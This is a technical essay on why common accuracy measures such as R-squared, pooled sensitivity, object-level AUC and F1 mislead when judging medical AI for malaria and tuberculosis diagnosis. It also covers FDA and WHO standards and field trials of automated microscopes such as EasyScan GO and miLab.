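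Uncorrected false positives lengthen the measured half-life, because their number stays roughly constant while the parasites disappear. In a hypothetical example, a patient starts with 10,000 parasites per microlitre and has a true half-life of 3 hours, so 39 remain after 24 hours. The model finds every parasite but also flags 200 harmless objects per microlitre, which are not subtracted from the count. It counts 10,200 at the start and 239 at the end, which gives a half-life of 4.4 hours and makes an effective drug appear to work slowly.

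Subtracting the expected 200 works only if this patient's slides have 200 false positives. With 240, the corrected half-life is 3.4 hours. With 160, the corrected density at 24 hours is −1, and the analyst can't take its logarithm. Efficacy studies follow patients for weeks, so a later slide might help. Once a patient's parasites have gone, everything the model flags is a false positive, so the slide gives an estimate of F for that patient, provided the stain has not changed.

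The analyst could also stop earlier, before false positives make up most of the count. With the same 200 uncorrected false positives, the first 12 hours give a half-life of 3.3 hours instead of 4.4. But random errors affect the estimate more over a shorter period. The 25% error that changed the half-life from 4.8 hours to 5.1 over a full day would change it to 5.5 over half a day.

A drop in sensitivity during treatment is more dangerous, because it makes resistance look like successful treatment. Young parasites normally have a round nucleus and a crescent of cytoplasm. According to Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning, after treatment they often lack visible cytoplasm and appear on a thick film as dark dots that closely resemble a common kind of harmless object. A model trained on untreated patients could easily miss them.

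Suppose S falls by half over the first day. If a patient's parasites have a true half-life of 6 hours, their number drops from 10,000 to 625, but the model's count falls as if only 312 were left. The half-life then appears to be 4.8 hours, and a resistant infection looks sensitive. Developers can't detect this error with slides from newly diagnosed patients, however many they have. They need labelled slides from several points during treatment so they can measure S separately at each.

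### Why R-squared hides the errors that matter

Developers often compare a model's counts with a microscopist's by fitting a straight line and reporting R-squared, which measures how closely the points follow the line. A value of 1 is a perfect fit. When densities range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, a few dense infections determine the result almost completely. Take four invented patients:

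| True density | Model's estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | +300% |
| 500 | 100 | −80% |
| 5,000 | 6,000 | +20% |
| 100,000 | 98,000 | −2% |

R-squared for these patients is above 0.999, although the model is wrong by a factor of four for one patient and five for another. Fitting the logarithms of the densities instead lowers R-squared to 0.84, which at least suggests a problem.

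Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning prefer a Bland–Altman plot, which shows the difference between each patient's two measurements against the density. With the differences as percentages, the first two patients stand out. Percentages suit clearance curves because a half-life depends on ratios between counts, so a 50% error at 200 parasites per microlitre distorts the slope as much as a 50% error at 20,000. The plot doesn't show which count is wrong, though. A microscopist's count has the same kinds of error as a model's, so some of the disagreement may come from the reference count.

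### Estimating how common resistance is

Surveillance aims to estimate what share of infections in an area are resistant. When resistance is rare, false positives can outnumber real cases, as they do in tuberculosis screening.

Suppose a health ministry uses a diagnostic model with the usual 90% specificity to read day-3 slides. Even if the drug has cleared the parasites from every patient, the model will report parasites in about 10% of them, which is the threshold for suspected resistance under WHO's 2015 definition. If the model also reads one slide a week for four weeks of later follow-up, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly report returning parasites at least once in about a third of cured patients. Genetic tests should reveal these errors, but they add to the cost of monitoring.

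The distortion is easy to calculate for any test of resistance:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

With a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, a true resistance rate of 3% gives an observed rate of 7.7%. An area below WHO's 5% threshold would appear to be well above it. Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

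Here it is (0.077 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90, which returns the correct 3%.

The correction depends on knowing the specificity almost exactly, as it does in surveys for intestinal worms. If the ministry assumes 95% but the specificity in the field is 93%, the corrected rate comes out at 5.2%, and the area is over the threshold again. If the specificity in the field is 97%, the corrected rate is 0.8%. Chance adds uncertainty too. In a survey of 200 patients, a corrected estimate of 3% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to 7% or 8%.

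Rechecking the positives with a more accurate method is often the better solution. In that survey, about 15 of the 200 patients would test positive, and a reference laboratory could retest all 15 at modest cost. This would remove the false positives, so the ministry would only have to adjust for the few resistant infections the first test missed.

### Choosing a drug for one patient

A correction can make a total accurate, but it can't show which of the 15 positive patients have resistant infections. A doctor choosing a drug needs each patient's result to be right.

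This question rarely arises with artemisinin. Measuring a half-life takes a day or more of treatment, and most patients recover on the standard combination anyway. WHO warns that partial resistance should not make doctors hesitate to prescribe it. Bacterial infections are different, because the laboratory result often determines which antibiotic the patient gets.

FDA guidance from 2009, which later FDA guidance still refers to, sets acceptable error rates for automated tests of common bacteria, with separate limits for the two kinds of error. The tests are compared with a standard laboratory method that grows the bacteria overnight in different concentrations of the drug.

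| Error | FDA's name | Likely harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test calls resistant bacteria susceptible | Very major discrepancy | The patient gets a drug that may fail | 95% confidence limits of 1.5% (lower) and 7.5% (upper), as a share of resistant bacteria |
| The test calls susceptible bacteria resistant | Major discrepancy | The patient misses an effective drug and may get a broader one, which encourages further resistance | 3% of susceptible bacteria |

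For very major errors, the confidence interval for the error rate must have an upper end below 7.5% and a lower end below 1.5%. In a small study, the 7.5% limit is harder to meet. By an exact calculation, a test that makes no such errors still needs at least 48 resistant samples to pass, and with 100 it can make two errors but not three. In a very large study, the 1.5% limit is harder to meet. With 1,000 resistant samples, the test can make about 23 errors, or 2.3%.

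Separate limits matter because resistant bacteria are usually a minority. If 5% of samples are resistant, a device that calls every sample susceptible agrees with the reference method 95% of the time. This exceeds the 90% overall agreement the FDA also looks for, even though the device misses every resistant sample, a very major error rate of 100%.

Routine samples may contain too few resistant bacteria to measure that rate, so the FDA advises manufacturers to add stored strains with known resistance. A manufacturer that still has too few should state on the label that the test's ability to detect resistance is unknown. Developers of machine-learning models could reasonably do the same for drugs that are poorly represented in their data.

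### WHO's standard for tuberculosis resistance tests

Tuberculosis bacteria grow so slowly that a full set of culture-based resistance tests can take two months. In 2020 only about one in three people with tuberculosis resistant to rifampicin, a main first-line drug, was diagnosed and treated. In 2021 WHO therefore published a target product profile for rapid resistance tests for use in small local laboratories, which it reissued in *Target product profile for tuberculosis diagnosis and detection of drug resistance* (2024). The required sensitivity, measured against culture, varies by drug.

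| Drug | Minimal sensitivity | Optimal sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Rifampicin | Over 95% | Over 95% |
| Isoniazid and fluoroquinolones | Over 90% | Over 95% |
| Seven others, including bedaquiline and linezolid | 80% | Over 95% |

Specificity must be at least 98% for every drug. Results should be ready in under six hours so the patient can start the right treatment the next day.

*Updating the WHO target product profile for next-generation Mycobacterium tuberculosis drug susceptibility* (MacLean, Miotto and colleagues, 2023) describes how WHO arrived at the profile. Forty-six people answered a first survey and agreed on 42 of 47 proposed features, but not on accuracy, price or which drugs to include. Another 85 commented on a revised version before a final meeting.

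The minimum of 80% reflects what is technically possible more than what patients need. Rapid tests detect known mutations, and researchers have not yet identified all the mutations that make the bacteria resistant to newer drugs such as bedaquiline. Missing one resistant infection in five would be far outside the FDA's limits for common bacteria. That miss rate is easier to defend when the alternative is waiting weeks for a result or having no test. The profile cites modelling in which a rapid test needs a combined sensitivity of 88% to be more cost-effective than culture. MacLean and colleagues add that WHO could still recommend a product that falls short of some minimums if it offers important public health benefits.

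The profile itself points out a weakness in its specificity requirement. If 3% of patients have resistant tuberculosis, a test with 99% specificity has a positive predictive value of only 74%. At the minimum specificity of 98%, the predictive value would be about 60%, so two in five patients who test positive would lose an effective drug unnecessarily. Raising the predictive value above 90% would take a specificity of about 99.7%. Where at least 20% of patients have resistant disease, a specificity of 97% is roughly enough. One remedy is to test for bedaquiline resistance only in patients with confirmed rifampicin resistance, among whom it is more common.

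A patient can also carry a mixture of resistant and susceptible bacteria. The minimal requirement is to detect resistance when 20% of the bacteria are resistant, and the optimal requirement is to detect it at 3%. Culture can detect it at 1% for most drugs. A developer who tests a model only on pure samples would not learn whether it meets either requirement.

A hypothetical model that predicts rifampicin resistance with 93% sensitivity and 99% specificity would estimate, before correction, that 3.8% of infections are resistant in an area where the true figure is 3%. That is close enough for many surveillance purposes and easy to correct. But the model would not meet WHO's minimum sensitivity for choosing one patient's treatment. It would also fail the FDA's limit for common bacteria, if that applied, because 7 errors in 100 resistant samples put the upper confidence limit for the error rate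 at about 14%.

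## Which common accuracy measures mislead, and what can replace them?

Most malaria models label objects, such as single blood cells or dark specks, whereas clinics diagnose patients. Technical papers usually score the labels using the AUC, precision and a combined measure called F1, all of which standard software calculates automatically. A model can do well on all three and still misdiagnose most patients. Similarly, parasite counts can be badly wrong even when R-squared is high.

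### Pooled sensitivity

Researchers often pool the parasites from all their patients and report the share that the model finds. *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis* gives an example with four infected patients, one with 50,000 parasites per microlitre and three with 300 each. Suppose the model finds every parasite in the first patient and none in the others. Its pooled sensitivity is 98% (50,000 of 50,900 parasites), but its patient-level sensitivity is only 25%, because it misses three of the four patients. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning consider this example realistic, because slides differ so much that a model can work on one and fail on the next.

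Pooled sensitivity can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model finds only half of the parasites in the dense infection but all of them in the three light ones. Its pooled sensitivity is 51%, yet it could diagnose all four patients if its false positives were few enough for 300 parasites to stand out. A developer comparing the two on pooled sensitivity would choose the first model, even though it misses three patients.

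When parasites from all patients are pooled, a patient with 50,000 parasites counts 167 times as much as one with 300. Researchers should instead calculate sensitivity separately for each patient, as in the limit-of-detection formula, and report how much it varies between patients. They should also report the share of patients correctly diagnosed, the specificity, and the patients' parasite densities. Repeating the sensitivity calculation on random parts of the pool doesn't reveal the variation between patients, because each part contains objects from all of them.

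### The AUC for objects

A model with an AUC of 0.999 still scores an uninfected red cell above a parasite in 0.1% of random pairs. At 100 parasites per microlitre, a thin film has about 50,000 uninfected red cells for each parasite, so on average 50 of them score higher than the parasite. A cut-off low enough to detect the parasite will also flag those 50 cells. To reduce the 50 to one, the model would need an AUC of 0.99998.

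The AUC for objects also depends on what the developer counts as a harmless object. On a thick film, this could be only the specks that closely resemble parasites, any dark blob, or every pixel in the image. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.80 on 100 parasites and 100 lookalikes. The developer then adds 900 faint specks that all score below every parasite. The AUC rises to (100 × 0.80 + 900 × 1) ÷ 1,000, or 0.98, although the model still makes the same mistakes.

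Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning recommend the free ROC curve (FROC) instead. It plots sensitivity against the number of false positives per microlitre of blood, so easy objects that cause no false positives do not change it. A reader can also compare the false positives with the 100 parasites the model has to detect. The rate should use a clinical unit, such as a microlitre of blood or ten millilitres of urine, because a rate "per image tile" means nothing to a clinician. An FROC curve drawn from pooled objects still does not show differences between patients.

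Calculating the AUC over patients removes the imbalance of 50,000 to one, but the same model will have a higher AUC in a hospital with dense infections than in a village with light ones. Most of the curve also covers specificities that no clinic would accept. If malaria diagnosis needs a specificity of 90%, the model's sensitivity at a specificity of 40% is irrelevant, but it still adds to the area.

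Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond validation loss*, use a restricted version of the AUC that they call the "sliver" AUC. For a required specificity of 90%, it is the area under the leftmost tenth of the ROC curve, divided by 0.1 so that a perfect model scores 1. This equals the model's average sensitivity over specificities from 90% to 100%. Random guessing scores 0.05, compared with 0.5 on the ordinary AUC. In their illustration, a model with an ordinary AUC of 0.96 has a sliver AUC of 0.77, while a model with an ordinary AUC of 0.90 has a sliver AUC of 0.82, so the second model is better for a clinic that needs high specificity.

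A simpler alternative is to report the sensitivity at the required specificity. If the use-case instead requires a certain sensitivity, as in some tuberculosis screening, the developer reports the specificity at that sensitivity.

### Precision and F1

Precision is the share of flagged objects that are parasites. It is the positive predictive value applied to objects instead of patients, so it depends on how common parasites are in the sample. If a model finds all the parasites at 10,000 per microlitre with a precision of 0.99, it also flags about 100 harmless objects per microlitre. These come from the stain and the rest of the blood, so there are about as many of them in a lighter infection.

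| Parasites per microlitre | False positives per microlitre | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The model is the same in every row. A paper that tested it on dense infections could truthfully report 0.99, but a clinic using it near the required limit of detection would find that half of the flagged objects were harmless. Many data sets artificially raise the score in the same way, because their makers include roughly equal numbers of parasites and harmless objects. It is better to report the number of false positives per microlitre and how much that number varies between patients.

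F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low if either is low, so a model can't get a high F1 by flagging everything in a sample where parasites are rare. But F1 has the faults of both measures. It changes with the density of parasites, as precision does, and when researchers calculate it from pooled objects, the densest infections dominate it. It also gives a missed parasite the same weight as a false alarm, a trade-off that isn't derived from a clinical task.

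An F1 score means little without the proportion of positive cases in the test set, as a test by Al Kafi and colleagues shows. They reduced the contrast of their cell images to see how well their model would cope. The model began labelling almost every cell as infected, and its specificity fell to 0.4%, but its F1 was still 0.68. About half of the test cells were infected, so labelling every cell as infected would score about 0.67. If only one cell in 50,000 were infected, the same strategy would score 0.00004.

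When precision is measured on patients, at the prevalence of the clinic that will use the model, a clinician can use it to judge how far to trust a positive result. F1 has no similar interpretation for patients, and net benefit is better when a single number is needed.

### A standard for patients, applied to cells

Confusing cells with patients can lead to a false claim about clinical readiness. In *A COCO-Formatted Instance-Level Dataset for Plasmodium Falciparum Detection*, Wilm, Rivera Monroy and colleagues (2025) improved the labels on a public set of thin-film images from 193 patients. To check the new labels, they trained a model to find infected cells. In one test, its recall (sensitivity) was 0.91. The paper compares this with a WHO recommendation that trained microscopists recognise at least 0.90 of infected samples. It acknowledges that the model reaches 0.90 for cells, but still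 concludes that the system "meets the minimum competency level required in a diagnostic setting".

The WHO standard treats each patient's slide as one sample, so the task is to diagnose the patient. According to the published figures, the test images contained about 1,000 red cells per patient, 3.3% of them infected. That corresponds to roughly 170,000 parasites per microlitre, about a thousand times the density on WHO's positive slides. At 100 parasites per microlitre, 1,000 red cells would include no parasite about 98% of the time, so no model could diagnose 90% of such patients from these images, however well it labelled the cells.

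False positives would also be a problem. The model's precision of 0.86 implies about 170 false positives among 33,000 uninfected cells, an error rate of 0.5%. At that rate, there would be about 25,000 false positives in a microlitre of blood.

The claim also relies on the better of two results. When Wilm and colleagues swapped the training and test images, recall fell to 0.77, below 0.90 even for cells. These objections don't affect the paper's main contribution, a better-labelled data set. But a health official who read only the paper's conclusion could think the software was as good as a qualified microscopist.

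Rajaraman, Antani and colleagues (2018) made a related mistake in *Pre-trained convolutional neural networks as feature extractors toward improved malaria parasite detection*. They used their model's sensitivity and specificity for single cells to calculate that 11 red cells have to be tested to return 10 positive results. But half of the 27,558 cells in their data were infected. In a patient with 100 parasites per microlitre, only about one in 4,500 samples of 11 red cells would contain an infected cell.

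### The same patient in training and test data

Even a well-chosen measure misleads if the test data overlap with the training data. A microscope slide provides hundreds of cell images, all with the same stain, lighting and camera. If a developer divides the images at random, cells from one patient end up in both the training set and the test set. The model can then learn to recognise the slide, and if it came from an uninfected person, that is enough to label every cell on it correctly. This problem, called data leakage, inflates the test score because recognising a familiar slide doesn't help with a new patient.

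Rajaraman and colleagues measured the effect by testing their model in both ways, on images from 150 infected and 50 uninfected people.

| Result for single cells | Cells divided at random | Patients kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| Sensitivity | 98.1% | 94.7% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 97.2% |
| AUC | 0.999 | 0.991 |

The error rate nearly tripled, from 1.4% to 4.1%, although the drop in accuracy looks small. False positives rose from 0.8% to 2.8% of uninfected cells, or from about 40,000 to 140,000 per microlitre of blood. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to differences in staining between patients.

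Leakage does not explain the much larger drop, from 96.9% to 78.0%, that Al Kafi and colleagues cite as further evidence of it. The figures come from a 2019 conference paper, *Smartphone-Supported Malaria Diagnosis Based on Deep Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues), which kept patients apart throughout. The 96.9% is the share of small image patches that the model labelled correctly, and the 78.0% is the share of patients it diagnosed correctly. Al Kafi and colleagues attribute the figures to a 2020 paper by Yu and others. *Malaria Screener* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which describes a phone app, repeats them from the conference paper.

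The patch results alone can explain why the patient results were so much worse. The app examined 400 candidate patches in each image, and there were about 23 images for each uninfected person. If the model mislabelled harmless patches at its overall rate of 2.6%, it would have found about 240 false parasites in each uninfected person's images, which could easily be more than the number of real parasites in the images of a patient with a light infection.

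Both accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. Only about 8% of the patches contained parasites, so calling every patch parasite-free would have been right about 92% of the time. Of the 200 patients, 150 had malaria, so calling everyone infected would have been right 75% of the time, only three percentage points below the app. The patient-level precision of 90% also depends on how many of the patients were infected. With the app's sensitivity of 79% and specificity of 74%, precision would be about 25% in a clinic where one patient in ten has malaria.

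The mistake about leakage is understandable, because researchers use "patient-level" in two senses. Rajaraman and colleagues use it for a test in which no patient's cells appear in both the training and test data, but which still scores single cells. Yang and colleagues use it for a score in which each patient counts once. A study needs both the separation of patients and the per-patient score. Al Kafi and colleagues report leakage of 3 to 19 percentage points from these two studies, but only the 3 points are leakage.

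Other malaria studies have the same weakness. In *Deep Learning for Smartphone-Based Malaria Parasite Detection in Thick Blood Smears*, Yang, Poostchi and colleagues (2019) cite one that reported an average precision of 97% but divided its data by image, so the same patient may have been in both the training and test sets. They warn that software that does well on image patches may not do well on whole patients. Their own test used different patients from those in the training set, but all 150 patients in their data had malaria, so it could not measure how often the software would misdiagnose a healthy person.

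Even when training and test images come from different patients, they can come from the same hospital. In all of these papers except the one that divided its data by image, the images came from Chittagong Medical College Hospital in Bangladesh. A model tested on them was also trained on images made with that hospital's stains and cameras, and could do much worse elsewhere.

### What happens when developers choose a model by the wrong measure

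In two projects intended for clinical use, Delahunt and colleagues tested whether a misleading measure leads developers to keep a worse version of a model. In each project, they held the model's design fixed and changed only the measure used to choose a version.

The first project was a device that detects *Loa loa*, a parasitic worm, by filming fresh blood in a thin tube and looking for movement. Health workers need the test before mass drug campaigns because people with very many worms can react dangerously to the drug. If the blood clots before filming, the worms can't move, and the device may wrongly clear someone. The developers therefore added a model to recognise clotted blood. The model scored one frame from each of seven videos per patient, and a rule then chose which video's score decided the patient's result.

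Two automatic searches then tried many combinations of settings, one looking for the highest AUC over videos and the other for the highest AUC over patients. The two winning combinations were about equally good at classifying videos, but the one chosen by patient-level AUC was much better at classifying patients. Among the combinations tried, the two AUCs were not correlated, so improving the video AUC did not tend to improve the patient AUC.

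The experiment's set-up may explain part of this result. One of the settings is which video decides the patient's result. This setting doesn't affect the AUC over videos, so a search guided by that AUC can't tune it. A competent developer might use per-video results to choose the other settings and then use per-patient results to choose the deciding video, which could close some of the gap. The experiment didn't test this.

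The second project was a model that distinguishes twin from single pregnancies in ultrasound videos, for clinics without trained sonographers. The videos came from Zambia and the United States. Training proceeds in rounds called epochs, and developers must choose which epoch's model to keep. They usually rely on the validation loss, which measures how far the model's scores are from the correct labels for patients kept out of training. When this loss stops falling, they assume further training would only fit the model to peculiarities of the training data.

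Delahunt and colleagues trained the model for 40 epochs and calculated several measures after each. The project required a specificity of at least 90%.

| Measure on the validation data | Epochs it favoured |
|---|---|
| Validation loss | 22 |
| Ordinary AUC | About 20, with no change afterwards |
| Sensitivity at 90% specificity | 29 onwards |
| Sliver AUC above 90% specificity | 39 |
| Distance between the scores of twins and singletons, relative to their spread | 35 |

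The scores of twins and singletons overlapped less in the later epochs than at epoch 22. Sensitivity and specificity also changed more gradually around the required operating point, so a slightly misplaced cut-off would do less harm. The researchers judged epoch 35 the best in this respect.

The two kinds of measure disagreed partly because of very early pregnancies. Twins are hard to recognise before about 80 days, and every version of the model gave these early twins low scores. By epoch 35, their scores were extremely low, although the model was separating the other pregnancies better. The usual loss penalises such low scores for twins heavily. A twin pregnancy given a probability of 30% adds 1.2 to the loss, while one given 1% adds 4.6. If the cut-off is 50%, the model misses both, so the difference doesn't matter to the clinic.

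Validation loss depends on whether the probabilities are realistic, but the AUC and its restricted version do not. This difference would matter to a clinic that used the probability itself, for example to decide whom to scan again. The later model would also be a poor choice for a clinic that sees many women before 80 days. So the clinical measures are better only if they reflect what the clinic will do.

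In both experiments, the researchers judged each model on the same validation patients they had used to choose it, with no separate test group. Picking the best of 40 epochs by sensitivity at 90% specificity tends to favour an epoch that was partly lucky on those patients. The evidence of success is also partly circular, since a model chosen by a measure naturally does well on it. The plots of scores are more independent evidence, but the researchers interpreted them by eye. The paper doesn't give the number of patients, and its detailed results for twins come from one of five divisions of the data, though the other four gave similar results.

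The experiments show convincingly that the measures can favour different models, a result the researchers call unsurprising. They don't show how many more patients a clinic would diagnose correctly if it chose its model by one measure rather than the other. A fair test would be to choose one model by each measure and compare both on new patients.

### When the standard measures are useful

Delahunt and colleagues do not recommend replacing the ordinary loss during training. Training makes thousands of small adjustments, and each has to change the loss slightly so that the method can find the better direction. Sensitivity at a fixed specificity stays the same until some patient's score crosses the cut-off, then jumps. A loss calculated over objects changes smoothly because there are so many of them, sometimes thousands per patient. Recognising a parasite is also easier to learn than recognising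 an infected patient, and a clinician can check the objects the model marks. Developers use the clinical measure afterwards, to choose settings or decide when to stop.

Restricted measures are less stable in small studies. If a study has 50 uninfected patients, the sliver AUC above 90% specificity uses only the five of them with the highest scores. Replacing one or two of those five could change which model looks best. The ordinary AUC uses all 50, so it may be a better guide when patients are few and the competing models have ROC curves of similar shape.

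The ordinary AUC also makes sense before anyone has chosen an operating point. WHO's minimum specificities for tuberculosis screening range from 60% to 98%, depending on the type of test, and programmes may choose a cut-off to suit their laboratories. Optimising a model only above 90% specificity could make it worse for a programme that needs a sensitive first test. This reason for using the ordinary AUC no longer applies once the model's use is known.

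A stronger reason to keep reporting the AUC is that it helps readers compare studies. The AUC doesn't require researchers to agree on a cut-off, and unlike precision and F1, it doesn't change just because one data set has a larger share of ill patients. But it does change if the patients are easier to diagnose. Comparisons are therefore reliable mainly when the models have been tested on the same patients, though papers keep making weaker comparisons for reasons that have more to do with publishing than with medicine.

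Object-level measures can at least rule a model out early. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning give the example of a pooled rate of 5,000 false positives per microlitre, which is clearly too high if the model has to detect 100 parasites. A developer doesn't need a large group of patients to learn this. A good pooled score is much weaker evidence, because the model could still fail on three patients out of four.

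The most detailed general guidance on these choices is Metrics Reloaded, a framework by an international group of researchers in medical image analysis. A developer first describes the problem, including what the clinician wants to know, what the objects look like, how unbalanced the data are and what the model produces. The framework then sorts the task into a category, such as classifying whole images, detecting objects or tracing their outlines, and suggests measures for it. For malaria, the developer would have to state whether the model is meant to diagnose a patient or to locate parasites. A model that does both needs separate measures for each task.

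A companion paper, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2024), covers how such measures go wrong. Its authors include Van Calster and Collins, whose guidance on predictive models also starts from the clinical decision. A later commentary, *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025), attributes much of medical AI's failure to reach clinics to validation that doesn't reflect the clinical task. This is plausible, but the effect of poor validation is difficult to separate from that of other obstacles, such as cost.

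Which model is best can depend on the measure used. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (Raehse, Schlapbach and Chopard, 2026) compared models that predict when doctors will reduce or stop a child's antibiotics in intensive care. Models with similar AUCs could differ substantially in F1 and in the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity over all cut-offs. These differences mattered most for rare outcomes. Models that used a child's history over several days had better precision and sensitivity than models that used a single day's summary, but the simpler models gave more realistic probabilities. A pharmacist with time to review only the ten most promising cases a day would probably prefer the models that use several days' history, while a doctor who acts only above a stated probability would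 have reason to prefer the simpler ones.

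## What has happened when models were tested in clinics?

A model can fail in a clinic because its developers aimed at the wrong requirement. Even if they aimed at the right one, it can fail because the clinic's slides, pictures or working conditions differ from those they prepared for. A better accuracy target would fix only the first kind of failure. Developers have run field trials of automated malaria microscopy for a decade, and unfamiliar slides have caused many of the problems.

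### EasyScan GO on reference slides

EasyScan GO is a scanning microscope made by Motic, with software from Delahunt's group at Global Health Labs. In *Performance of a fully‐automated system on a WHO malaria microscopy evaluation*, Horning, Delahunt and colleagues (2021) tested the system on an earlier, 55-slide version of the WHO test for microscopists.

| Task | Correct | WHO level |
|---|---|---|
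| Detecting malaria | 33 of 35 slides (94%) | 1 |
| Identifying the species | 29 of 35 slides (83%) | 2 |
| Counting parasites to within 25% | 10 of 20 slides (50%) | 1 |

These scores somewhat overstate the device's performance. WHO's template calls for infected slides with 80 to 200 parasites per microlitre, but most of the slides with species other than falciparum had over 1,000. The seven falciparum slides used to test detection were within the intended range, and the device missed two of them. Horning and colleagues doubt that the denser slides affected the detection score, because the other species are easier to recognise.

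The species score overstates how well the device identifies species, because WHO's scoring counts a negative result on an uninfected slide as a correct identification. The device named the right species on nine of the 15 infected slides. Horning and colleagues expect it would have dropped to Level 3 on a slide set that matched the template.

The device took 54 minutes per slide, while WHO allows a person ten minutes. Its developers had also set the software's final cut-offs using 48 other slides from the same Philippine slide bank as the test slides.

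### EasyScan GO in eleven countries

In *Field evaluation of the diagnostic performance of EasyScan GO*, Das, Vongpromek and colleagues (2022) ran the same version of the software on 2,250 slides from 11 countries in Africa, Asia and South America. None of the 11 sites had supplied training slides. Two microscopists read each slide independently, and a third reading settled disagreements. An outside expert then graded the quality of a sample of slides from each site, so the researchers could separate the sites with better slides from the rest.

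| | Sites with better slides | Sites with poorer slides | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.1% | 94.2% | 91.1% |
| Specificity | 85.1% | 51.5% | 75.6% |
| Counts within 25% of the microscopists' | 27% | 17% | 23% |

Specificity was low because slides from some of the new sites had far more parasite-like specks than the cut-off allowed for. The developers had set the cut-off to give a specificity of 90%, which is what clinics need, but they used slides from the places that supplied their training data. The specks probably also explain the higher sensitivity at those sites, since enough false detections will make an infected patient count as positive even if the software misses the real parasites.

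In a clinic where 10% of feverish patients have malaria, a device with the overall accuracy figures would correctly diagnose malaria in 91 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly diagnose it in about 220. Human experts read the poor slides accurately. Das and colleagues suggest adjusting the cut-off at each site for now. They think software that adapts to new slides would be better, but they can't predict when anyone will achieve it.

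Light infections were a separate problem. The device found 57% of infections below 200 parasites per microlitre and at least 90% of those above. (The paper's discussion gives 40% for the lightest group, without explaining the difference.)

WHO has two scoring schemes, and the device's level depends on which one applies. The quality assurance manual uses a single detection score, on which the device got 82% right and reached Level 2. The manual for research microscopy also limits false positives, to 2.5% of uninfected slides for Level 1 and 10% for Level 3. The device exceeded the 10% limit, so it was at Level 4. The stricter scheme seems more useful here, because a single score can obscure a high false positive rate like the one in this trial.

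The device also counted parasites poorly. When the same device read the same slide twice, the two counts could differ by about a factor of three. If a patient's parasites have a true half-life of 4.8 hours, and the second of two counts taken a day apart is wrong by a factor of three, the half-life would appear to be either 3.6 or 7.0 hours, depending on the direction of the error. Those values are on opposite sides of the usual cut-off for drug resistance.

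### A target met in London

Rees-Channer, Bachman and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of an automated microscope using machine learning*, tested EasyScan GO on blood from 1,202 travellers who had returned to London. Sensitivity was 88% and specificity was 89%, both just below the 90% the developers had aimed for. The laboratory prepared its own slides following a single protocol.

Even so, the device raised 122 false alarms alongside 99 correct diagnoses, because only 9% of the travellers had malaria. More than half of its positive results were wrong, although its specificity was very close to the 90% target. Whether this matters depends on how the device is used. It displays pictures of the suspected parasites, so a microscopist could check the 221 positive slides instead of reading all 1,202. But nobody would then check the slides of the 14 infected patients it had missed, and falciparum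 malaria can kill within days. A London hospital with experts on hand needs much higher sensitivity more than it needs to meet the specificity target.

The device distinguished falciparum from other species in 97 of 99 cases, but it labelled all the other species as vivax. Six of the 18 counts between 200 and 2,000 parasites per microlitre were within 25% of the expert's count, but WHO requires half for Level 1.

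### miLab: a machine that makes its own slides

If poor slides cause the errors, the machine could prepare them instead. miLab, from the South Korean company Noul, takes a drop of blood, spreads and stains a thin film inside a disposable cartridge, and reports a result in 15 to 25 minutes. It normally examines 200,000 red cells, or 0.04 microlitres of blood.

Four studies compared miLab, an automated microscope for detecting malaria parasites, with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which detects parasite DNA and finds infections too light for any microscope. *Diagnostic accuracy of an automated microscope solution (miLab™) in detecting malaria parasites* (Abdel Hamid, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in two Sudanese health centres. *A digital microscope for the diagnosis of Plasmodium falciparum and Plasmodium vivax* (Ewnetu, Badu and colleagues, 2024) reports the use of miLab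 in Ethiopia and Ghana. *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of miLab™ for detection of malaria parasites* (Addae, Awortwe-Quaicoe and colleagues, 2026) describes work with three Ghanaian clinics, and *Automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis in a reference laboratory in nonendemic settings* (Martín-Ramírez, Lanza-Suárez and colleagues, 2026) describes work with Spain's national malaria laboratory.

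| Place | People or samples | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan, software alone | 190 | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| Sudan, after an operator checked the positives | 190 | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| Ethiopia, falciparum above 20 parasites per microlitre | 659 | 96.3% | 86.0% |
| Ghana (2024), falciparum above 20 parasites per microlitre | 991 | 74.6% | 96.3% |
| Ghana (2026) | 300 | 94.2% | 99.0% |
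| Spain, after an expert checked the unclear results | 400 | 62.8% | 95.4% |

The sensitivities aren't comparable, because they depend on how many very light infections PCR found in each place. In Spain, ordinary microscopy also detected only 62% of the infections. In Sudan, every patient whom microscopists diagnosed had at least 351 parasites per microlitre, so the study provides little evidence about the light infections that are hardest to find.

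miLab's specificity was 86% in Ethiopia and 96% in Ghana with the same software, although specificity should vary less when the machine controls the slides. The result surprised Ewnetu and colleagues, who could not rule out mixed-up samples. In each of 23 Ethiopian samples without parasite DNA, miLab had flagged between one and five cells. One flagged cell in 0.04 microlitres of blood corresponds to 25 parasites per microlitre, and five correspond to 125. A cut-off high enough to reject these false alarms would also reject many infections at the required detection limit of 100 parasites per microlitre. Examining more blood would help to separate false alarms from infections, but only if the number of false positives did not vary too much between patients.

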